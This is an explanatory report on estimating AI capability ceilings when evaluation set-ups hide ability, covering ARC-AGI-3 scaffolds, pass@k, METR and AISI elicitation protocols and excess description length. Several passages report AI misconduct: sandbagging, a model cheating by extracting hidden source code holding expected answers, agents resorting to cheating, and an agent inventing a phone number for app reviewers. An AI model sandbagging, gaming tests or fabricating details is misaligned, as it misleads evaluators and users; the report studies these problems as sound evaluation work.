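# Estimating what an AI system can do when its test set-up hides part of its ability

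## How AI abilities are tested and how a test can hide them

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. An evaluator gives the system tasks, grades the results and reports a score. The score depends on the model, which is the trained network that reads and writes text, and also on the instructions the model receives, the software around it and the computing time the evaluator will pay for. A model may therefore be able to do considerably more than its score suggests. Evaluators try to close this gap by improving the set-up. Some also look at how the score rose as the set-up improved and estimate how high it could go.

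GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 100% on a test in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the same test in the standard set-up (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The choice of set-up also determines which company ranks higher, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking with 81.2%.

The test is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions at each step. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. A score of 100% means the player finished every level of every game in no more actions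 than that human baseline.

The two set-ups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, through both at several levels of reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts). The scores and the cost of each run were as follows.

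| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. An evaluator who had only the middle column would badly underestimate it. The gains from added effort in that column shrink from 16 points to between four and five, then to between three and four, which would naturally suggest a limit not far above 63%. More effort could not make up for the lost memory, and the effort curve gave no sign that memory was the problem.

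The argument for the standard set-up is that it tests every company's model under the same conditions, so differences between scores reflect the models more than the skill of the people who prepared them. The adapter's advantage is that it resembles how OpenAI trains and sells its models. In remarks that appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer but rejects software that is custom-made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format.

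The higher figure is the better guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra *can* do. Solving a game by fair means shows that a model is able to solve it, but a failure may have many causes besides lack of ability. The 70.3% is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it is poor evidence that the other 30 points are beyond the model's ability.

### One agent at work

An agent is a model that acts repeatedly and sees the result of one action before it picks the next. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that plays the ARC-AGI-3 games within nine hours on a single graphics card, without internet access. Its model is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which anyone may download. On its own, such a model only takes in a sequence of tokens, or word pieces, and produces more tokens.

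The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model, and it handles everything else. When a game begins, the scaffold puts together a prompt, the model's starting text, with instructions and the current state of the game. The model writes out some reasoning and an action to take. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Frieder's agent sends its actions in short batches, each testing a guess about the rules, such as that a certain key moves the blue block.

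The agent also has tools, which are programs or resources outside the model that it can use through the scaffold. The important one here is a set of files. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and a long game exceeds that limit. So the agent saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to the files, which it can still read after the earlier text has left the context window.

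The scaffold must stop at some point, so many evaluators set a token budget, which caps the text a model may read and write while attempting a task. In Frieder's case, the limits of nine hours and one card serve much the same purpose. The games and their scoring rule make up the benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks used to compare different systems.

Frieder also changed the model itself. To fit it onto the available hardware, Frieder pruned parts of it, stored much of the rest at three bits per number, and then fine-tuned the compressed version to help it keep the original's behaviour. Fine-tuning is further training, usually brief, after the long initial training that gives a model its general abilities. After six hours of play, one of Frieder's entries switches to weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks,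 a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. None of this training used the test games.

Frieder's best entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The paper credits many complementary choices rather than any single component, so it is hard to say how much of the score comes from the model and how much from the engineering. Evaluators call such work elicitation when it aims to bring out abilities a model already has, and they call the resulting difference in score the elicitation gap. Determining whether a given piece of training brought out an ability or added it is a separate, harder problem.

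### Counting repeated attempts

Even with the set-up fixed, a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, because the scaffold normally draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A score from single attempts can therefore hide a good deal. The usual measure for several attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then each fails with probability 1 − *p*, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so

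pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model succeeds at a task once in a hundred attempts on average, it has a 1% chance of succeeding in a single attempt. The chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, in a hundred. The chance rises because the evaluator allows more attempts, since the model learns nothing between them.

The formula holds for one task at a time and can mislead when applied to the average score of a whole benchmark. Suppose that a model averages 1% over a hundred tasks. If its chance is 1% on every task, a hundred attempts at each will solve about 63 of them. If it always solves one task and can never solve the others, a hundred attempts at each will still solve only one. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but a hundred attempts that all lack the same necessary tool will all fail. Someone also has to recognise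 the successful attempt, which is easy in a puzzle game that moves on to the next level but much harder for an essay or a laboratory plan.

### How a set-up lowers a score

An obstacle here means anything in a test set-up or a model's habits, other than a lack of ability, that lowers the score. Evaluators can remove some obstacles more fully than others, but the common ones are easy to recognise.

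Lost text is perhaps the simplest way a test can hide ability. If a long document pushes the instruction "give the answer in metres" out of the context window, the model will answer in feet and fail. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6 Astra, had a similar problem when it scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

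Zeng and colleagues took the same model to 95.35% on the same public games with Schema, a scaffold that has the model write each game's mechanism as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Some of that gain comes from selection, because when a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher effort and kept the better result. Schema is also harder to place on Chollet's line than OpenAI's two settings, because its designers worked out a method for discovering the rules of unexplained games and gave it to the model. Even so, the repaired score of 38.3% was well under half of what the same model could reach with this help and its weights unchanged.

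A missing tool can also hide ability. A model that can't run the program it is repairing has to read the code to find errors that a programmer would find by running the tests.

A model can also run out of tokens before it finishes a problem. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports on a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which scored 7.9% on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. On 93% of them, it repeated itself until it hit the cap of 32,768 tokens. With its long-form "thinking" mode switched off, the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% under the same cap. Raising the cap might have done little for a model stuck in a loop, so the looping was as much an obstacle as the cap. GPT-6 Astra also raised the score to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the model's weights. Similar edits to a small Google model that rarely loops raised its score only from 6.8%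 to 7.7% at most. This is what one would expect if the edits to Qwen mostly stopped the looping and added little mathematical skill.

Refusals can also hide ability. A model that declines to look for a security flaw in a piece of software scores zero on the task, whether or not it could have found the flaw, so evaluators of dangerous abilities often ask developers for a version with fewer safeguards. Wrongly formatted answers are a more trivial problem but can lower a score just as much. For example, an automatic grader that accepts only "0.5" will mark "one half" as an error.

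Lastly, a model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, it might give wrong answers to chemistry questions because something in the prompt suggests that a high score would lead to restrictions. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts sandbagging among the things users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about.

A test set-up can also make a model look more able than it is. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated often. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted such attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving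 them out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. A success proves ability only if the model didn't cheat, and a more generous set-up can give a model more opportunities to cheat.

### Who needs the hidden figure

Developers need an estimate of what a model can do when they decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 assesses threats from biology, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). An underestimate is the dangerous mistake for such a decision, because people keep improving the set-up after release and the developer does not control who they are. For example, the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%.

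METR made such a judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement.

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, also want to know what a determined person could get a model to do if they tried to misuse it. Such a person will try prompts the evaluator didn't use and will make more than one attempt. Even a 1% chance of success per attempt is a concern when the attacker can easily make many attempts and tell which one worked.

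Forecasters need the figure because they extrapolate from scores recorded on different dates. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%, and many people compared that with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As Constantin notes, the 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter and the 7.8% from the standard set-up. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise, but a forecaster who uses 99.9% attributes the new scaffold's contribution to the model. Using the standard set-up throughout does not fully solve the problem, because OpenAI's experiment suggests that the 7.8% was itself too low.

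All these people want to know the best score a model could reach if the obstacles were gone, which nobody has observed. This ceiling depends on how much help and expense one allows, so someone has to define it before anyone can estimate it. The next question is how to extend a trend in scores towards a ceiling that no test has reached. The hardest question is when such an extension is sound, since a curve like GPT-6 Astra's in the standard set-up can level off more than 30 points too low.

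## What a capability ceiling is and which obstacles count as removable

A capability ceiling is the best score that a given model can reach on a given kind of task within a stated allowed effort. The allowed effort is the set of methods and resources that an evaluator may use to raise the score. For example, it might permit any prompt of up to 2,000 words, a command line, and ten attempts at each task with an automatic check on the answers, but no further training. Call this set *E*, and let *S*(*e*) be the score the model would average if the evaluator ran procedure *e* many times on tasks of that kind. Then

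ceiling(*E*) = the maximum of *S*(*e*) over all procedures *e* in *E*.

Allowing more effort can never lower the ceiling, because all the old procedures remain available. A score from any permitted procedure shows that the ceiling is at least about that high, but setting an upper limit requires an argument about all the permitted procedures that nobody ran.

The definition uses an average because the best of many noisy results is usually too high. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly with every prompt. Each score will typically be about five points above or below 50%, and the best of the 20 will be near 59%. An evaluator who reports 59% as the ceiling overstates the model's ability, because the extra nine points are due to luck and the same prompt would score about 50% on new questions.

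A model's "true capability" is not a definite number unless the effort is stated, and people often use the phrase without stating it. If there are no limits, *E* includes prompts that contain the answers. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that when an input is long enough to hold the finished answer, the system only has to read and repeat it. *E* also includes endless attempts. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program named UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random, so it has some chance of writing any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts. If attempts are unlimited and a checker picks out the right one, UNIFORM's ceiling is 100%, as is every other system's.

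Testing the model without any help does not give a fixed value either. A bare network only produces probabilities for the next token, so someone has to choose the prompt, how to sample tokens and when to stop. Capability is a fact about the weights, which are fixed, but they determine a range of scores, one for each level of effort allowed. GPT-6 Astra's best scores on ARC-AGI-3 are 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter. These are lower limits for two different ceilings, and there is no single true ceiling.

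### Plausible enhancement and work budgets

METR's 2024 guidelines for elicitation are meant to measure the abilities that people could probably reach with a plausible amount of further work on a trained model. They allow for further work because someone may steal the weights and fine-tune them, and users of a widely sold model will try many prompts and tools. A developer might also have adjusted the model so that it fails the particular tasks in the test but keeps most of the ability behind them.

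"Plausible" has no fixed standard, so two evaluators can agree about every run they have read and still disagree about the ceiling if one has a hobbyist in mind and the other a government laboratory.

Sunehag replaces the adjective with two numbers. A work budget caps how much computation the system may use, and an input bound caps the length of what it receives beyond the task itself, including hints. The system's capability is then the set of performance levels it can reach within both limits. The input bound is necessary because unlimited hints could replace the computation that the work budget is meant to cap. In one example, a program searches for a secret string of ones and zeros by testing candidates in order. If the string has 20 digits and comes last in the order, the program needs 2^20 tests, or about a million. A hint that gives the first ten digits reduces this to 1,024, and a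 hint that gives all 20 reduces it to one.

The same paper treats reliability as a separate quantity. Sunehag compares two versions of a model that can both write the correct answer with the same resources when the input dictates their tokens. When they generate their own tokens, one succeeds in 10% of its attempts and the other in 40%. To reach 90% reliability, the weaker version needs 22 attempts and the stronger one needs five.

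These numbers are easier to check than METR's wording, but they leave out the work of finding a good procedure. Anyone can now run Schema, the scaffold that sharply raised GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score, but nobody could before Zeng and colleagues designed it. Sunehag's framework accounts for this work as acquisition depth, the least work needed to produce a system with the required ability. Evaluators seldom report anything similar. An allowed effort of "ten million tokens per task" should also specify how long the evaluator may search for the scaffold, perhaps two engineers for two weeks. METR's wording is useful here because the evaluator can judge whether two weeks is sensible only by considering who will use or misuse the model.

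### Competence, masks and trying

People distinguished having an ability from showing it long before language models existed. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a given occasion. Tiredness and distraction affect performance but not competence. Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to models with the example of Kevin, an imaginary man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and keeps this ability when somebody dims the lights. They argue that a language model's prompt and sampling method are like the lighting. Giving every model the same prompt may therefore be unfair, since the prompt can hamper one model more than another.

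The main objection to the distinction is that it gives no rule for sorting failures into those of competence and those of performance. A model's defenders can attribute every failure to performance, so no result would ever count against its competence. Linguists at least have independent evidence about human memory and attention. A speaker who loses track of a long nested sentence can often work it out on paper, which suggests that their memory failed but their grammar was intact. With a model, the dispute is often about whether a weak memory belongs to the model or to its circumstances.

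Philosophers have met a similar difficulty with dispositions, which are tendencies a thing has even when it is not showing them. A glass in a cupboard is fragile although nothing is breaking it. A vase in thick bubble wrap is also fragile, but it would survive a blow because the wrapping masks its fragility. A styrofoam cup is not disposed to break when struck, but it would break if someone who hated styrofoam destroyed it at the sound of the blow. Philosophers call this a mimic. The vase and the cup are counterexamples to the simplest analysis of dispositions, which *Extended Intelligence* (2022) takes from David Lewis. On that analysis, a thing has a disposition if and only if it would give the relevant response when it met the stimulus.

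Both have counterparts in testing. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer, its success mimicked an ability it may not have had. As an example of a mask, Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter, a program that blocks every harmful answer before the user sees it. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability and only the filtered product lacks it. The two have separate ceilings because the allowed effort includes removing the filter for the model but not for the product.

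The objection to masks is that they can be used to excuse any failure. A fragile vase would break if struck, provided that nothing interfered. But if "interference" means whatever keeps a fragile thing from breaking, the analysis is circular. Likewise, "the model would succeed but for the obstacles" is an empty claim until someone lists the obstacles. Stating an allowed effort is one way to list them in advance.

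Harding and Sharadin's own account adds a condition about trying. They hold that a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. By "trying" they mean that the model's output is best explained as directed at the task, and they do not assume that the model has intentions. The evaluator tests for trying by altering the input. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer will be correct, but if the evaluator changes 23 to 24 and the answer is still 57, the model was not adding. A model that is adding will change its answer when the numbers change, but not when only the wording changes.

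An evaluator using this method writes many questions, tests the model on them under several sets of conditions, discards outputs that were not attempts to answer, and looks for a set of conditions under which the remaining outputs are reliably correct. The method handles memorised answers and lucky guesses well, whereas simple scores count them as successes.

Harding and Sharadin discuss an objection of their own. If refusal training worked perfectly, no prompt could make the model attempt a harmful task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to say that it can do the task. Drawing on the literature on human abilities, they suggest requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. For a model that writes text, availability depends on how probable the relevant outputs are.

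A bigger problem for measuring ceilings is that the account sets no limit on "some background conditions". The test for trying excludes a prompt that gives the answer, because the model is then only repeating it, but it does not exclude a prompt that gives a method. GPT-5.6 Sol was presumably trying to win the ARC-AGI-3 games both with only its memory repaired and with Schema, where it scored far higher. The account does not settle whether Schema is a fair background condition or undue help from its designers. Specifying an allowed effort settles by stipulation which conditions count, while the test for trying helps decide which successes count.

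### METR's sorting of failures

METR's guidelines give a procedure for answering these questions, starting with basic elicitation. The evaluators give the model at least some fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, let it reason in writing, and supply a command line and a way to manage tasks too long for the context window. If they have several versions of the model or the scaffold, they use the best. If the model still follows instructions noticeably worse than its predecessors, it needs more elicitation.

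Next, the evaluators run the agent on development tasks, which they may study as closely as they like, and keep separate test tasks for the final score. They read the failed runs and sort the causes as follows.

| Failure | What marks it | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix helps on nearly all tasks | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix or patch every one | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
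| Real | No obvious fix, and more work may or may not help | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Make an honest attempt to fix it | Let the failure stand |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix on one task may do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it without tailoring the agent to these tasks, or decide to patch it | Patch it if that was the decision; otherwise let it stand |

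Evaluators can stop work on the development tasks once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop once they have dealt with the five leading causes of failure.

A habit should count as spurious only if an attentive person could spot and correct it without knowing the subject, and if it recurs, mostly in the same direction. For example, if an agent always assumes its tasks are easier than they are, a sentence in the prompt might correct this. But if it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens its plans will use, METR counts the failure as real. A similar distinction applies to missing knowledge. Lacking today's date is a spurious problem because the date is useful on any task, whereas a hint that helps with only one task would supply part of the solution.

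METR tried the method on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, using 77 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. Trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and six as tradeoffs. The most common type of mistake was bad reasoning, with 43 cases.

METR then patched one type of mistake, in which the agent jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. The researchers took ten failed runs and rewound each to the point of the mistake. They sampled several possible next actions from the model, kept the first that did not contain the mistake, and let the run continue, repeating this whenever the agent jumped again. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

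One option in the guidelines is to count runs like these as successes. That would have credited the agent with ten successes, but patching produced only four. Removing one obstacle often exposes another. The loops may also be spurious, since the guidelines list repetitive behaviour as a spurious habit, so further patching might have raised the total to as many as seven. If the same four-in-ten rate held for all 78 spurious failures, fixing them would turn about 31 into successes. But ten runs is a very small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate extends from about 12% to 74%.

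Under the guidelines, evaluators look for signs of problems after the test. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests overfitting, meaning that the evaluators have adapted the agent to the particular tasks they studied. The suspicion is stronger if the agent also fails in different ways on the two sets. In that case, evaluators should, if possible, also test a less tailored version, in case the tailoring has lowered the test score. Another sign is that scores vary widely between runs of the same task. Six runs that score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, for example, may point to ambiguous instructions, a crashing tool or a lucky guess. Reruns and exclusions that lower the total suggest that someone wants the model to look weak.

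Finally, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added is large enough. They do not have to rule out that another team would find a strategy that works after trying a hundred.

### Protocols from government institutes

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), focuses on how to conduct the experiment. Researchers following its checklist establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also guard against leakage, in which information from the test questions gets into the development work. They find and fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the known prompting techniques. They report failed methods as well as successful ones, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures.

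AISI also relates elicitation to the people who might misuse a model, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Someone who knows no chemistry, for example, can't write a good chemistry prompt or judge the reply. Evaluators can therefore choose how much elicitation effort to allow based on what a given group could manage. A single model then has several ceilings worth estimating, perhaps one for a lone amateur and a higher one for a well-funded group.

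In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on AISI's protocol. Evaluators who follow it divide their questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for free exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. These shares are a starting point, and the absolute number of questions matters more. Evaluators also record what they changed at each step, why, and with what effect. When the aim is to find out what each model can do, they may use different prompts for different models, but they must grade all the answers by the same rules.

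NAAIMES says the level of elicitation should suit the evaluation's purpose, which is not always to find the model's maximum capability. For example, an evaluator may want to know how a customer-service model will normally behave. In this report's terms, the allowed effort is then narrower.

Unlike NAAIMES, which reserves the final questions until all tuning is over, METR lets evaluators read failed test runs and repair them. Repairs at that stage tend to push the score up, because evaluators look harder for undeserved failures than for undeserved successes. METR accepts some of this bias to avoid an underestimate. The two also differ because NAAIMES mainly covers automatically graded questions, which are often plentiful, whereas tests of agents tend to have few tasks. Holding back 20–30% of METR's 77 tasks would leave 15 to 23 for the final test, and a success rate near 50% on 20 tasks has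 a standard error of 11 percentage points. A sensible compromise is to report the score both before and after any repairs made at the test stage.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a model refuses to write code that exploits a known security flaw. METR classes ethical refusals as spurious, because a little fine-tuning will probably remove them. Removing the refusal and rerunning the task gives evidence of the model's ability, but counting the refusal as a success doesn't, since the model might be both unwilling and unable. Harding and Sharadin would discard refusals as non-attempts and judge the model on the rest, but if it refuses 98 tasks out of 100, two attempts are too few to judge by. Under a budget definition, whether the refusal counts as removable depends on access. A customer who can only type prompts may never get past it, while a thief who has the weights can remove it by fine-tuning,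 so the same model has a different ceiling for each. NAAIMES therefore has evaluators record whether the safeguards were on and how anyone tried to get around them.

This case is unclear in ordinary language because "can" sometimes means "may". *Capabilities* (2024) separates the two senses. A student who has learned a programming language would lose that capability only if her brain changed, whereas a person's authority to issue orders comes from outside them. A filter around a model takes away something like permission. Refusal training is harder to classify because it changes the weights.

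Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Harding and Sharadin would normally deny that it has the ability, because they require reliability, but they add that a single success may be worrying when the task is harmful. A definition based on a budget of attempts gives a more exact answer. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the model needs 2,302 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, so it can do the task within that budget but not reliably within ten attempts. The scaffold must also recognise the successful attempt because, as Sunehag notes, a correct draft that the system discards does not count. But one success gives only a rough estimate of the rate. The 95% interval runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the number of attempts needed could be anywhere from about 400 to about 91,000.

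Poor use of long context is harder to classify under METR's scheme. The guidelines class it as real when a model struggles to use information from earlier in its text, or when an agent cannot compress what it has learned enough to fit the context window. But a summary that is too short and omits something important counts as a tradeoff, and a scaffold that wrongly cuts off the instructions counts as a spurious bug. These failures may look alike, because in each case the agent acts as though it had never read the information. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to find out whether the information was still in the context window. If it was not, the scaffold is the first thing to check. If it was, the weakness is more likely to be the model's own, though a scaffold that repeats key facts near the end of the prompt might still work around it.

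In the remaining case, a person helps the agent past one step. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators should allow such help on long, messy tasks in real settings, which they run only once or a few times and judge by reading what the agent did. An agent that stops at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, may be able to do the rest of the work. A person can solve the puzzle and let the agent continue, provided that the evaluators record when, why and how anyone stepped in.

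In Kapoor and colleagues' first trial, Claude Opus 4.6 built a simple breathing-exercise app and published it on Apple's App Store. The agent wrote and submitted the app in 45 minutes, and approval took ten days. People intervened five times. Four interventions arose from Apple's requirements or from faults in the test, such as a login step where Apple deliberately blocks automated clicks. Kapoor and colleagues count the fifth as unnecessary, because they had already given the agent the login details it could not find. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and nobody noticed at the time.

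It seems fair to say that the agent could publish an app with a little help. Another example in the same paper is less clear. Researchers asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and resorted to cheating, but one of them, Claude Code, succeeded with human guidance. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate an agent's performance from the help it received.

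Sunehag's input bound suggests separating them by how much the helper told the agent about the solution. A helper who clicks "Allow" on a login screen reveals almost nothing, but one who suggests an idea for the network's design may reveal most of what the agent needs. Small hints can also add up. In the search for a 20-digit binary string, a helper who answers 20 yes-or-no questions can give away the whole answer. The evaluator should therefore record the helper's exact words as well as the number of interventions.

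### Whether the sorting holds up

METR described its categories as informed guesses. It had not confirmed by experiment that they are natural groups, or that failures in each would respond to further work as expected. The patching of GPT-4o is some evidence that spurious failures can be overcome, but the experiment had no comparison group. Rewinding a run and drawing new actions gives the agent another chance, which might also have overcome some of the failures that METR called real. Showing that the sorting matters would require giving both kinds of failure the same treatment and finding that the spurious ones are overcome more often.

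A failure labelled "real" may still be removable. Under the guidelines, the label covers failures without an obvious fix, including those that a better scaffold might cure but only with a lot of work. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up, GPT-6 Astra had to carry its discoveries forward in its own notes, which is close to one of METR's examples of a real failure. The adapter removed nearly all of the shortfall without changing the weights. An evaluator who had labelled those failures real and left them uncorrected would have followed the guidelines but underestimated the model's ceiling.

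So the sorting depends as much on what evaluators know how to fix at the time as on the model. A long list of spurious failures is still good evidence that a score is too low, and it helps the evaluator decide what to fix next. A list of only real failures is much weaker evidence that the score is near the ceiling. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, neither did better than the best public model it had already evaluated, but METR still could not confidently set an upper bound on what the models could do.

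The guidelines propose having another team try to raise the score and comparing the original estimate with what agents later achieve, which could expose such mistakes. If evaluators also kept their labelled failures and reran the same model with each new scaffold, they could find out how often it succeeds within a year at tasks where its failure was labelled "real".

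## Uncovering an ability versus teaching one

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on 10, then 100, then 1,000 worked chemistry problems, and its score on new problems rises from 35% to 50% and then to 60%. If the examples only corrected a bad habit, such as stopping before the last step, the scores are heading towards the limit of the original model's ability. If the examples also taught the model chemistry, the scores are heading towards the limit of a different system, one that has studied the subject. The evaluator can't tell from the scores alone which limit they are approaching.

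For some purposes, it may not matter whether training uncovered an ability or taught it. When the allowed effort includes fine-tuning on 1,000 worked problems, the 60% counts towards the ceiling either way. But the two cases differ in what a person needs to reach that score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability that is already present, whereas teaching a new one takes more information. To teach the chemistry, for example, someone must first have the thousand problems with correct solutions.

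### Counting what training adds

Donoway and colleagues propose to tell the two apart by how much a model has to absorb from its training examples. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is built on the loss, which is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and a model that is certain of it has a loss of zero. The evaluator records the loss on each training example just before the model first trains on it. When training is over, the evaluator measures the final model's average loss on new examples. Then

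EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*), summed over all the training examples,

where ℓᵢ is the recorded loss on example *i* and *L* is the final model's average loss on new examples.

The paper explains the formula with a story in which Alice has a set of questions and answers, Bob has only the questions, and both start with the same model. Alice could train her copy and send it to Bob, but that might mean sending billions of numbers. Instead she sends the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, and both train on each answer as it arrives. Answers that the model already expects take few bits to send. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice. EDL is the number of bits she sent minus the number she would still need to send the same quantity of new answers using the final model. It measures the information that training has moved from the examples into the weights.

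Suppose two models are trained on 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both end with a loss of 0.1 bits on new questions. The first model already has the skill and needs only five examples to identify the task. Its excess loss, measured above the final 0.1 bits, is 0.9 bits on each of those five examples and zero afterwards, for a total of 4.5 bits. The second model has to learn the skill, so its excess loss falls steadily from 0.9 bits on the first example to zero on the last, for a total of 45 bits. Tests before and after training would give identical results for the two models, although the second absorbed ten times as much information.

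Donoway and colleagues examine the measure with five toy models of learning. In one, the labels are random. A model might memorise the answers to 100 coin flips, but it would still need 1 bit for each new flip, so its EDL is zero on average. Memorising therefore doesn't count as learning a skill. In another, a skill matters only on rare questions. If the skill lowers the loss by 1 bit on 1% of questions, learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits per question. This is a problem for evaluators of dangerous abilities, because a small EDL could hide a new skill that few of the test questions require. They would do better to measure EDL only on questions that need the skill.

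A third toy model illustrates how teaching an ability might look different from uncovering one. Suppose a task involves 50 equally common concepts, and the model must see all of them before it can handle new questions reliably. That takes about 225 random examples on average. As the model gets close to seeing them all, each further example adds more usable information, so EDL per example can rise with the size of the training set before it falls. For an ability that is already present, it should fall from the start. Researchers can use this difference without deciding how many bits are too many for uncovering. However, learning to write "The answer is 7" instead of "7" can easily obscure the pattern. Donoway and colleagues discuss this problem in another toy model and recommend scoring only the answer itself.

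The remaining toy model shows how a single example can help so much. A model may have several relevant skills and lack only a sign of which one to use. On average, a label can't carry more information about the underlying rule than its own entropy, so Donoway and colleagues overstate the point when they write that it can. A yes-or-no answer therefore carries at most 1 bit, but a worked solution several lines long can carry hundreds, more than enough to pick out one skill among thousands.

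The framework is theoretical, and the shapes of the learning curves are assumptions. It covers supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, but not reinforcement learning. EDL also depends on the training method. With a lower learning rate, the first model in the invented case might need ten examples instead of five, and its EDL would double to 9 bits although its skill was the same. A model that learns nothing also has an EDL of about zero, so a low EDL suggests that training uncovered an ability only if the score also rose substantially. Donoway and colleagues leave open whether the growth of EDL with more data could predict a capability ceiling.

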